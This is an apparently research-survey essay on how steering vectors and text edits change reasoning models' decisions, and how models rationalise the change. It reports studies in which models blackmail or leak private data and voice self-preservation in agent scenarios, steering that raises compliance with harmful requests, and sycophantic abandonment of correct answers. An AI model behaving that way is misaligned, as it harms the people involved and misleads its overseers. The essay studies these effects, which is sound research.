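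In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for the same behaviors from seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included instructions, examples or the answer itself. They tested all the vectors on the same plain prompts. Some vectors from different formats were nearly at right angles (cosine similarity as low as 0.07), yet no format clearly steered better than the others. Several quite different directions can therefore influence the same behavior. A change of format can't explain the null result for GPT-OSS-20B, because Cox and colleagues built and tested their vector on the same kind of prompt.

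### Does the written reasoning carry the answer?

Cox and colleagues suspect that GPT-OSS-20B resists steering because of how OpenAI trained it. Reinforcement learning rewards a reasoning model for answers it reaches through its chain of thought, so the final answer may come to depend more on that text and less on the model's state before it. This would explain why early predictions were worse for this model on most tasks, and why steering failed even on the anachronisms task, where the predictions were good.

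The results of Esakkiraja and colleagues seem to support the opposite conclusion. Steering at the highest strength changed about twice as many of Qwen3-4B's decisions to a tool call when the model reasoned as when it didn't.

Steering may change the answer by changing the reasoning that determines it, but this alone doesn't explain why the two results differ. Cox and colleagues steered every token of the reasoning too, so GPT-OSS-20B's text should also have shifted toward the wrong answer. Some other difference between the experiments must matter, and there are several candidates.

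One difference between the two studies is the task. Cox and colleagues steered only away from correct answers, and a model that reasons about whether an iPhone existed in 1945 can rediscover the relevant fact at any point. Deciding whether to call a poorly matched function is more a matter of judgment. Another difference is that Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the prompt too, while Cox and colleagues began after it.

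The model's architecture may also explain why steering fails. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Steering could change which networks process a token, with unpredictable effects. Esakkiraja and colleagues left the model out of their steering experiments because they thought its architecture called for a different technique. But the architecture doesn't always prevent steering, since Kortukov and colleagues steered the same model on some datasets and the tool-use vector worked in another mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters.

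The disagreement remains unresolved. A direct test would steer both models on both tasks, at the same positions and over several layers, and vary the length of the reasoning.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes steering Qwen3-4B with emotions such as fear while it made choices about risk. Steering only the reasoning, not the answer, did not reliably weaken the effect. Steering can therefore act through the reasoning instead of directly favoring a word in the answer. Cox and colleagues could not separate these two possibilities in their experiment.

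*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) is evidence against attributing too much influence to the reasoning text. In four reasoning models, most segments of the reasoning did not change the decision to refuse or comply, and even a very short opening was usually enough to determine it. Refusals may be unusual, since models often decide early whether to refuse.

### How flip rates mislead

Steering along a direction can flip answers just because adding a large vector damages the model, and a model reduced to guessing changes about half of its yes/no answers. If steering flips 70% of answers and a random vector of the same length flips 40%, the direction itself accounts for roughly 30 percentage points, assuming both vectors do the same amount of damage.

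Steering can produce flip rates well above 50%, higher than guessing could, by making the model give the same answer to every question. If the model answers "yes" to everything, for example, every earlier "no" flips. Researchers can detect this by including questions with different correct answers and checking whether the steered model still distinguishes between them.

The random-vector control also affects comparisons between models. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, steering outperformed random vectors by a wider margin in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B than in the smaller models. The margin was wider because random vectors disrupted these two models less, so it reflects greater robustness to noise rather than unusually effective steering. The researchers also steered only questions that the model had answered correctly, but ran the control on 50 random questions, including some with wrong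 answers. If wrong answers are easier to flip, the control flipped too many answers and the comparison understates the advantage of steering.

Unreadable answers add more uncertainty because the count excludes them. Researchers could show how much by counting them first as all unchanged and then as all flipped. If 35 of 100 responses flip and 30 are unreadable, the range is 35% to 65%. For GPT-OSS-20B, Cox and colleagues omitted the random-vector control at steering strengths where fewer than half of the responses were readable.

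Readable answers can be misgraded too. Aamir and Bin Adil give the example of a model that abandons a correct answer by saying that it's not Mars, it's Venus. A program that searches for "Mars" counts the answer as unchanged. When they used a language model as the grader instead, the measured rate of giving in rose by about 18 percentage points for Qwen and 24 for Llama. At first, their program recorded no wrong answers from this grader because it searched for the verdict "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT".

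They also counted separately the responses that withdrew an answer without giving another, which made up 8.2% of cases for Llama and 1.4% for Qwen. Adding these to the flips would make Llama look much easier to sway than Qwen (51% against 43%), although the two models switched to wrong answers at almost the same rate. Researchers face a similar choice in tool-call experiments, because a model that stops calling a function may have refused, answered directly, or asked for more information.

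### How reliable are steering vectors in general?

Researchers knew of problems with steering before it was applied to early decisions. Tan and colleagues showed in 2024 that the effect of a steering vector varies greatly between examples and that some behaviors are hard to steer. Braun and colleagues studied this in Llama-2-7B-chat by measuring how far steering shifted the log-odds toward the intended answer on 36 sets of two-option questions about the model's behavior and personality.

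The average shift was positive, but about a third of the questions moved the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. If the shifts followed a bell curve, having a third below zero would mean their standard deviation was more than twice their average. A stronger push wouldn't necessarily help. In the approximation above, the shift is α(s·v), so its sign depends on how s and v align for each question. If a question's answer moves the wrong way, increasing α moves it further in that direction.

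Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better for behaviors where the individual differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and where the two groups were well separated along the steering vector. A trained probe can separate the groups along some other direction, which may explain why some accurate probes were useless for steering. But good separation along the steering vector isn't sufficient either. Cox and colleagues used the same mean-difference direction to predict the answer and to steer in GPT-OSS-20B, and steering still failed in some cases.

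*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis, extends these findings and attributes the unreliability to behaviors that a single direction represents poorly. Steering those behaviors would require a push that varies with the activation, so a longer vector or a more accurate linear probe would not solve the problem.

Results from one model may not carry over to another either. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three related methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. This evidence is indirect, because none of the three methods adds a mean-difference vector. But the original studies of those methods each covered only a handful of models, as have most experiments on early decisions, so GPT-OSS-20B may be less of an exception than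 it seems.

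## What does the model write after its decision is pushed?

After steering changes a model's final answer, the model rarely writes that anything has gone wrong. It usually invents a fact or dismisses an obstacle so that the text leads to the new answer, though in some responses the reasoning still supports the old one. Researchers also use these texts to study whether steering changed the early decision or only what the model wrote later.

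### False premises and conclusions that don't follow

Cox and colleagues sorted the reasoning behind flipped answers by whether all its premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them. Since every flipped answer was wrong, sound reasoning should not have led to any of them.

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
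| At least one premise false | Confabulation | Hallucination |

"Hallucination" usually means any false statement by a model, but here it means reasoning that fails on both counts and is therefore incoherent.

In an example of confabulation, a model steered toward "yes" at a strength of 8 wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player and gave a wrong answer that followed from that premise. It had answered the same sports question correctly without steering. In an example of non-entailment, a puzzle told Gemma 2 2B that limes were the cheapest of three fruits and asked whether this was plausible. When steered toward "no" at a strength of 12, the model repeated that limes were the cheapest, then answered that the statement was implausible.

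Another language model, GPT-5-mini, assigned the labels. The share of incoherent responses rose with steering strength and was consistently highest on the logic puzzles. At a strength of 12, one response from Qwen 2.5 3B relied on the made-up word "choyevness".

When GPT-5-mini labeled 200 responses a second time, it gave the same label in 81.5% of cases. Random labels in the same proportions would agree about 41% of the time. In the first round, it labeled 108 responses incoherent, 47 confabulation, 40 non-entailment and 5 sound. In the second, it moved 24 of the 87 confabulation and non-entailment cases to incoherent, so it did not consistently distinguish those two categories from incoherent. Agreement between the rounds also doesn't show that the labels are correct, and Cox and colleagues report no comparison with human labels.

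Some of the responses labeled "confabulation" may be ordinary errors. For example, a puzzle stated that Mel finished a golf tournament above Ada, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote that Ada therefore finished above Mel. This model got about a third of the logic puzzles wrong without steering. The researchers classified only steered responses, so we don't know how often its unsteered mistakes would have received the same label.

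### Justifying a different action

Esakkiraja and colleagues compared each response at the highest steering strength with the model's original response. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as judges and assigned each change in reasoning to one of six categories. The table counts the flipped decisions on which the judges agreed, combined across both steered models and both benchmarks.

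| Change in the reasoning | Flipped into a tool call | Flipped out of a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated support: invents facts, settings or user intentions | 108 | 4 |
| Constraint override: notes an obstacle, then dismisses it | 48 | 0 |
| Inflated deliberation: hedges and re-evaluates much more | 0 | 29 |
| Decision instability: argues for one action, then shifts | 4 | 32 |
| Seamless divergence: argues fluently for the new action | 1 | 23 |
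| No meaningful difference | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 161 | 88 |

Invented support had its largest share in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, where it accounted for 53 of 58 agreed flips into a tool call. The other five were constraint overrides. Esakkiraja and colleagues also describe the "Baby Shark" example as a constraint override. In that example, the steered model wrote that the function did not fit the request, speculated about what the user might want, and made the call anyway.

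The large difference between the two columns may come more from the task than from steering. Many requests that the model originally declined lacked a suitable tool or a necessary detail, so it could hardly make a call without inventing something or ignoring the problem. Dropping a call only requires a reason for doubt. In the salon example, the model now wrote that "Pleasanton" might be incomplete without a state, produced almost three times as much reasoning, and asked the user for more information.

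The judges knew which response was steered and in which direction, which could have influenced their choices. They agreed on 62% to 93% of responses, depending on the setting. Two judges picking at random from six categories would agree 1 time in 6, not 1 time in 36, the chance level that Esakkiraja and colleagues use. The table leaves out a quarter of the flips into a call and more than a third of the flips out of one, because the judges disagreed about them. On BFCL, when the judges disagreed about induced calls, they most often disagreed between confabulated support and constraint override, so the exact split between those two is uncertain.

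A model can also make the rest of its text fit a new decision without writing anything false. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, a model wrote multiple-choice questions. In one case, steering the correct answer from A to B changed only the order of the options. In another, the question's meaning shifted slightly and the options changed with it, but the new answer was still valid.

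### Longer reasoning

Steering also often made the reasoning longer. The next table gives the average length of the reasoning at the highest steering strength, divided by its average length for the same requests without steering.

| Model and benchmark | Flipped into a call | Still no call | Flipped out of a call | Still a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 1.75 | 0.98 | 1.38 | 2.30 |
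| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 1.39 | 1.00 | 1.79 | 1.78 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.51 | 0.95 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 1.34 | 1.16 | 2.02 | 2.18 |

The reasoning got longer in all eight groups where the push flipped the decision. Where the decision didn't change, the reasoning ranged from slightly shorter to more than twice as long, so length is a poor sign of whether a push has succeeded. Qwen3-4B's reasoning hardly changed in length when a push toward a tool call failed, but it roughly doubled when a push against one failed. Some groups are small, such as the 11 calls that GLM-Z1-9B dropped on When2Call.

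Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report lengths for their unrelated control direction, so part of the growth in length could be a response to any disturbance. But steering can also shorten reasoning. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) describes steering Llama-3.1-8B to improve its logical reasoning. Reasoning that had led to a wrong answer became almost 10 steps shorter on average, while reasoning that had already been correct gained about 2 steps.

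### Does a flip show that the early decision changed?

Cox and colleagues defend their interpretation of the flips against two simpler explanations. One is general collapse, in which a large push damages the model's reasoning and causes wrong answers. They reply that random vectors of the same length flipped fewer answers, and that confabulation requires intact reasoning because the model has to choose a falsehood that supports the conclusion it is about to give. This is a good argument about the confabulated responses, but of the 200 responses that GPT-5-mini labeled twice, fewer than a quarter were confabulated and more than half were incoherent. Collapse could still explain a fair number of flips, especially when the push is large.

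The other explanation is that steering changes only the written reasoning, and the model then takes its answer from that text. The main evidence against this is the non-entailment cases, where the reasoning doesn't support the final answer. In the limes example, the text supports "yes" but the model answers "no", so something other than the text must have produced the answer.

That something could be the steering vector, which the researchers also added at the tokens that state the answer. Cox and colleagues accept that the non-entailment cases fit either account. In the Messi response, however, the false premise leads to the new answer, so the text alone could have produced that answer. Neither kind of response rules out both the steering vector and the text as explanations.

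The steering vector was computed entirely from activations before the reasoning, and adding it changes the content of the reasoning as well as the final word. This suggests that the direction has a meaning related to the answer, but it doesn't show that steering changed a decision the model had already made. If the direction represents "plausible", adding it at every token would favor claims that make a sentence sound plausible, whatever the model had computed by the end of the prompt. Neither these experiments nor the tool-call experiments settle whether steering changed the earlier decision, because in both the steering continued while the model wrote.

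*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that successful steering identifies a "control handle", a variable that can be used to change the model's behavior. Researchers need further evidence to claim that the model itself uses that variable in its computation, for example that the same vector works on other kinds of data and affects only what it should.

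Steering changes the model's decision partly through the text the model writes. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and reversed 94% of its decisions in one task. After they switched the steering off, the reasoning written under it still reversed 48%.

Changing the text does not always change the answer, though. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model mentioned one candidate, they replaced its layer 20 activation with the one from just before it mentioned another. The model then named the other candidate next in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, about as often as with no replacement.

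When the model was about to mention a wrong candidate, Han and colleagues could identify that candidate from the activation 97% of the time, but could identify the final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. In a different setup, with general-knowledge questions and Qwen3-8B, the final answer was easier to identify than the next candidate. A probe that works in the middle of the reasoning may therefore be detecting the next name in the text, and an intervention based on it may change only that name. The replacement affected a single token and left the puzzle's clues in the prompt, so a broader edit might have changed the answer. Han and colleagues also tried to steer the answer directly, but it did not change in any of 400 cases, and they draw no conclusion from this.

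### Editing only before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues propose stopping the steering before the phrase that introduces the final answer. If the answers still flipped, direct steering of the last word could not be the cause. A stricter test would change only the activations in the prompt, then let the model write its reasoning and answer without further steering. Any flips would then have to originate in the model's state before the reasoning.

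The edit would persist after the model starts writing, because every later token can attend to the altered activations in the prompt. Researchers could test whether these activations or the written reasoning change the final answer by swapping the texts. They would give the reasoning written after the edit to an unedited copy of the model, and the original reasoning to the edited model. A changed answer from the unedited copy would show that the text can change the answer, and a changed answer from the edited model would show that the activations can.

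Steering fewer tokens takes a stronger push, so the strength would need adjusting for each version. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used strengths of up to 50 on a Gemma model when steering only the last prompt token, and up to 3 when steering all tokens. For a Llama model, the maximums were 80 and 3.

Editing a single token may also be too narrow a test. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) changed a model's answers to logic problems by placing a short series of trained vectors before the prompt, then tried to undo the change by restoring the original activations at one layer. In a Qwen3.6 model, restoring them at every prompt token undid about 80% of the effect, but restoring them at the last token alone undid about 5%. A failed edit at the last token would therefore not show that the prompt as a whole had no influence on the decision.

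The closest existing experiment is in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026). Ou asked six reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters for a haiku on one topic, such as a cellphone. While each model processed the end of the prompt, Ou added activations recorded when the same model was about to write about something else, such as a quark. The models then wrote their reasoning and answers with no further intervention.

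Ou could reliably score the haiku from four models, and 95 of those 96 haiku were about the added topic. When Ou asked the models to quote the request, they named the added topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. Adding the activations for some other topic did not have this effect, so a general disturbance does not explain it.

Ou also tried adding a one-sentence warning to the prompt, naming the real topic. Only 3% of the haiku were about that topic alone, while 92% were still about the topic added by the push alone. In the smallest Qwen-based model, 46% of the reasoning texts written with this warning contained a story about the user. In one, the model wrote that the user had first asked for a quark and then "corrected themselves and said antibiotics", though the prompt never mentioned antibiotics.

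This is strong evidence that an edit made before the reasoning can last through to the answer, and that rationalization doesn't require continuous steering. However, a haiku's topic is easy to change because only the request makes a quark a worse subject than a cellphone, whereas a model answering a factual question can come across the relevant fact again while it reasons. Ou also added detailed activations from another prompt across a range of layers, which is a larger change than a push along one direction that separates "yes" from "no". The same test on yes/no answers or tool calls would be more informative.

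### When the model keeps or recovers its course

An unchanged decision is not necessarily evidence that the model resisted the push. Among the responses in the tool-call experiments that kept their original action, the two judges agreed on a label for 353. They found no meaningful difference in the reasoning in 239 of those, so many of these pushes may have been too weak.

In other responses, the model recovers. One user asked for the name and version of an application. When steered toward a tool call, the model first wrote that it needed a weather function. It then went through the available tools, found that none fit, and made no call, which was also the outcome without steering.

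McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied recoveries that are explicit in the model's text. They asked five models everyday questions, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering every generated token toward an unrelated topic. They took the steering directions from features of a sparse autoencoder and, for each direction, chose a strength at which the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model split a response into separate attempts only if the text explicitly started over.

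Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%, but the models also differ in architecture and training, so size may not explain the gap. In one response to the probability question, the 70B model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying positions, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, although the second included a stray reference to Snell's law, a rule from optics.

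Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart, so the steering must have caused the restarts. But the model may have noticed the off-topic text rather than the steering itself. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the beginning of an off-topic response and let it continue. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the response. On the same questions, the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the response. The off-topic text alone is therefore enough to prompt a correction, and continued steering makes it harder for the model to correct itself well.

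The text after the restart is harder to explain, because the model's first few relevant sentences could keep the rest on topic by themselves. The researchers took 447 recoveries and scored the continuation on a separate scale. Under steering, the continuation scored 8.7 with no relevant text before it, 30.4 after an equally long passage of ordinary relevant text, and 54.5 in the natural recovery. Relevant text thus accounts for about half of the improvement. The other half could come from something internal to the model, or the model's own correction could be more useful context than a generic passage.

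McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features involved in restarting. They selected 26 whose activity differed between matching and shuffled question-answer pairs. Setting all 26 to zero during steering cut the share of responses with repeated attempts from 7.4% to 5.5%, and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts were about as good as before. Setting 26 random features with similar activity to zero did not reduce restarts, so the effect is specific to the selected set.

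However, most restarts still occurred without the 26 features, and about half of the features were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text. The features contribute to restarting, but they aren't a detector for steering. On 20 new questions, removing them lowered successful recoveries from 5.0% to 3.8%, a drop of only about three responses, from 12 to 9.

An instruction had a much larger effect. When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it went off topic, the model restarted in 31.7% of responses and recovered in 14.8%. These rates may not apply to early decisions, because a flipped yes/no answer with a plausible justification is harder to spot in the text than an unwanted change of topic.

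### Recognizing a disturbed activation

Models can sometimes recognize that their activations have been disturbed. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) gave two sentences to eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters and disturbed the activations of one sentence. They either set random entries to zero (dropout) or added random noise, then asked the model which sentence had been disturbed. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. Random disturbances don't represent any concept, so the models could not succeed just by mentioning one that the researchers had added.

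The models were not merely drawn to the disturbed sentence. Over a range of strengths where they could locate the disturbance, they still answered simple questions about the sentences' content with at least 95% accuracy. When Fornasiere and colleagues showed only one sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed, no model gave a false alarm more than 12.6% of the time. Most models reported the strongest noise in at least 95.9% of cases and the strongest dropout in at least 66%.

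Models recognize steering vectors less reliably. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers told Gemma3-27B that they might add a concept to its activations and asked whether it detected one. At a moderate strength, it reported 10.8% of the added concepts and gave no false alarms. When they removed a direction associated with refusals, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%, so the model had been recognizing more than it reported. The base model, before it was trained as an assistant, gave about as many false alarms as correct detections. *Steering Awareness* (2025) shows that training can make much smaller models detect steering reliably.

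All of these tests included a question to the model about a disturbance, and none measured whether recognizing one helps a model keep its decision. When asked only whether it noticed anything unusual, Gemma3-27B detected fewer concepts and gave more false alarms. In the haiku experiment, Ou found that the models' reasoning never mentioned that someone might have altered them. Even a direct warning about tampering did not bring back the original topic.

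## Can a few changed words shift the answer instead?

Changing a few words of a model's reasoning, or objecting to its answer in one sentence, can reverse many answers, including some that a probe predicts almost perfectly before the reasoning begins. Text edits need no access to activations, so researchers can test some of them on the strongest commercial models. The results depend heavily on the wording and the model, and few of the methods rely on detecting the decision early.

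### Replacing the reasoning

Cox and colleagues sampled 50 correct answers for each combination of model and task and altered the reasoning behind them in two ways. In the first, they replaced all of it with an ellipsis and the words "So the best answer is:". In the second, GPT-5 rewrote it to imply the opposite answer. They required GPT-5 to make only minimal edits, such as adding a negation or swapping a word, and not to state the new answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

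| Task | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logic puzzles | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social questions | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 10–52% | 16–54% |

Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. The exceptions were Gemma 2 9B (52%) and Qwen 2.5 1.5B (32%), both on sports. The researchers did not rerun the models with the original reasoning, so some of these changes could be ordinary variation between runs. The near-zero rates on social questions suggest there was little such variation, at least on that task.

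A model can form an answer early and still revise it, because it draws on both the prompt and the reasoning when it states the answer. As a simplified example, suppose the log-odds of "yes" are 3 at the end of the prompt, a probability of 95%. An ellipsis adds nothing, so the answer stays "yes". Reasoning that implies "no" might add −5, which lowers the total to −2 and the probability of "yes" to 12%. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning that later reasons can overturn it.

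A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how easily text can change the answer. Early probes were almost perfect on both anachronisms and social questions, and removing the reasoning rarely mattered on either. Yet in every model, wrong reasoning changed far more answers about anachronisms than about social questions. Perhaps this is because one false fact, such as that iPhones existed in 1945, can settle an anachronism question, while one fact rarely settles whether an action is acceptable.

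Reasoning models are also sensitive to small errors. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) describes moving a model's correct conclusion to the start of its reasoning, then changing the number in it by 1 or 10. Accuracy fell substantially, even though the model still had all of its reasoning left to recompute the answer.

Sometimes no single sentence in the reasoning determines the answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a wrong option. They collected reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then removed the hint from the questions and pasted in longer and longer portions of that reasoning. Across 40 questions, the model usually gave the hinted answer gradually more often as they added text, so correcting one sentence of such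 reasoning might do little to change the answer.

### Single words

The "Okay" and "Alright" example from Kortukov and colleagues, with compliance rates of 70% and 40%, may rest on 30 continuations per opening rather than ten. The paper's appendix gives 30 for this model, and with that many, chance would be a fairly unlikely explanation for the difference. But the two sentences may have differed after their first few words, and the researchers picked the example as an illustration. It suggests that similar openings can lead to different compliance rates on one prompt, but it doesn't show how often this happens or that swapping the word alone would be enough.

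There is also broader evidence that different openings can lead to different answers. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) studied why models trained on worked solutions often solve fewer problems over many attempts than they did before that training. They link the loss to a few very common opening tokens, and they recovered part of it by making the openings more varied. However, they measured whether any of many attempts succeeded, not how often an answer changed.

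*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) tests an intervention between a text edit and steering. The researchers left the prompt unchanged but set to zero everything the model's attention had stored for one word. On school-level math questions where they had found a suitable word, this changed 23.0% of Qwen-3.5-4B's final answers. In 13.5% of cases a wrong answer became right, and in 4.6% a right one became wrong. More than half of the responses first diverged at an ordinary word rather than a number, a name or a logical term. Since the researchers selected both the words and the questions, a random word would probably matter less.

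Adding a word can also make a model correct itself. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that, in an earlier benchmark, 14 open models often fixed someone else's errors but missed the same errors in their own output. They failed this way 64.5% of the time on average, and adding "Wait" cut that rate by 89.3%. On the three datasets in that benchmark, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), "Wait" raised accuracy from about 50% to 96%, from 18% to 80%, and from 20% to 50%. These tests start from an error, so they don't measure how many correct answers the same word would make wrong.

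The timing probably matters too. *Oops, Wait* (2026) locates the point where the probability of the answer jumps. Models that wrote "wait" before that point were usually extending or reconsidering their reasoning, while those that wrote it afterwards were mostly double-checking a solution they had already reached. An inserted "Wait" may therefore change more answers before the jump than after it, but this comparison covers only words the models wrote themselves.

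### Inserting a sentence into the reasoning

Developers can also write an instruction directly into the chain of thought. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes adding short instructions at any point in the reasoning, without further training. Models then followed instructions and safety rules better, and attended more to the inserted words than to similar guidance in the prompt. *ThinkPilot* (2025) automates the search for short openings that produce a desired style of reasoning. Neither method reads the model's decision before choosing its text.

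Following an added instruction is easier than giving up a plan, and inserted sentences were much less effective when Macar and colleagues tested them on four reasoning models, including the full-size DeepSeek-R1. In their scenarios, an AI agent can blackmail someone or expose private information. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, ethical concerns or alternative options. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model's reasoning or from a different response by the same model. On average, they barely changed how often the models went through with the act.

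The researchers then had the model write many next sentences from the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects than inserted sentences and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Macar and colleagues suggest that inserted sentences fit poorly with the surrounding text, so the model ignores or soon overrides them.

Their figures on nearby text support the second possibility more than the first. In the blackmail scenario, 65% of handwritten sentences and 67% of the model's own sentences shifted the plan in the text immediately around them. Most handwritten sentences therefore had an immediate effect that didn't last to the decision. The advantage of the model's own sentences may also come partly from their position, since the model writes a doubt mainly at points where it might still change course, while a researcher can insert one anywhere.

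Deleting a sentence has a similar problem, because the model may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues counted how many times they had to resample before an idea stayed out of the reasoning. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect.

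### Choosing among the model's own sentences

Kortukov and colleagues turned this kind of selection into a steering method, Future Probe Controlled Generation. The model writes ten candidates for its next sentence. A probe, which is a small trained neural network, uses the activation at the end of each candidate to estimate how likely the model is to show a certain behavior by the end of its response. The method keeps the candidate with the highest estimate, or the lowest if the aim is to prevent the behavior, and repeats this for each sentence until the response is complete.

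The table shows how often four models displayed three of the six behaviors tested. Each cell gives the behavior's rate when the method selected against it, when there was no selection, and when the method selected for it.

| Model | Chose a smaller, immediate reward | Complied with a harmful request | Sided with a user who was in the wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5%, 46%, 89% | 29%, 70%, 90% | 14%, 70%, 94% |
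| Qwen3-14B | 4%, 26%, 77% | 36%, 48%, 72% | 33%, 70%, 88% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10%, 24%, 60% | 3%, 16%, 43% | 43%, 59%, 87% |
| QwQ-32B | 3%, 18%, 69% | 32%, 52%, 66% | 40%, 66%, 88% |

The rates moved as intended in all 48 cases, across four models, six behaviors and two directions, though some changes were small. For example, selecting against wealth seeking in GPT-OSS-20B lowered the rate only from 7.7% to 6.3%. These are average rates, so they don't show how many individual decisions flipped, but a fall from 70% to 29% means that at least 59% of the harmful responses disappeared.

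Selection works only if different sentences lead to different outcomes. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) identifies requests for which this is clearly true. The outcome varied widely between chains of thought for the same request, but hardly at all between answers that followed the same chain. If a model refuses after every plausible sentence, choosing among ten of them will not help. The method is therefore best suited to decisions that are still open when the reasoning begins. The average rates don't show whether it can reverse a decision that is nearly certain.

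How sentence selection compares with activation steering depends on the model. For the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Kortukov and colleagues considered only steering strengths that made fewer than 10% more responses unusable. Against steering at those strengths, sentence selection had a stronger effect on three datasets, about the same on one, and a slightly weaker one on refusals and on siding with the user. The paper's appendix instead reports an advantage for selection on all six. On Qwen3-14B, selection did better on every dataset except the one on survival instinct.

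On the two larger models, steering usually had the stronger effect when it worked. Sentence selection changed behavior on the three datasets where steering broke GPT-OSS-20B's responses, and on survival instinct in QwQ-32B, where steering had no effect. Weaker steering might have done better, and the two methods used different kinds of probe and training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much editing the text itself helped.

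Sentence selection generally damaged the output less than activation steering did. Kortukov and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds a text less predictable. On the DeepSeek model, perplexity rose in 9 of 12 settings with activation steering and in 1 of 12 with sentence selection, partly because the unsteered model proposes every sentence in sentence selection. Nearly all responses remained usable in most settings, but 15% were unusable when sentence selection pushed the DeepSeek model to side with the user, and 18% when it pushed GPT-OSS-20B toward wealth seeking.

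The response as a whole can change a lot even if the model could have written every sentence in it. Choosing the best of n samples produces a KL divergence from the original distribution of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten candidates and 0.19 for two. These limits add up over a response, so for 30 sentences with ten candidates each, the total could be as high as 42.

Writing ten candidates means generating about ten times as much text. Running time increased by less than that, probably because the computer can write the candidates in parallel. A run of 100 prompts on the DeepSeek model took 2 to 32 hours, compared with 2 to 20 for activation steering. Training the probe requires another set of resampled responses, which took 6 to 24 hours per run for this model. Choosing between just two candidates had a clear effect.

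### Challenging a finished answer

An even simpler intervention is to object after the model answers. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Each model then answered the question normally in a new conversation. If its answer was correct, the researchers presented an argument for another option, without claiming the model was mistaken, and asked again.

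Models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their correct answers. GPT-5.1, the only closed model, abandoned 23.4%. One-sentence arguments worked almost as well as ten-sentence ones, with average rates of 48.4% and 50.2%. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the rate by 7.1 percentage points on average, and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. Models gave up 21% of their correct answers in elementary mathematics and 81% on moral disputes.

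First answers that the models later abandoned contained more hedging than those they kept. Nikeghbal and colleagues did not use this warning sign to decide which answers to challenge, but anyone can check for it without access to activations.

They don't report asking the question again without an argument, so some of the models might have changed their answers anyway. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran this control on eleven closed models. They replayed a conversation up to the model's answer, added one sentence from the user, and asked for a final answer. The control left out only the user's sentence. The effect of an objection is the flip rate with it minus the flip rate without it.

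The control matters most when a model is unsure. On some of the longest arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 26% of its answers when the researchers only asked it to state them again. Without the control, they would have attributed those changes to the objection.

In the main test, the models judged whether actions in 240 short stories were morally wrong. The table shows the effect of two objections, in percentage points. In the first, the user states the opposite judgment ("wrong" or "acceptable").

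| Model | "I'm fairly confident this was wrong" | "I don't think your answer is right" |
|---|---|---|
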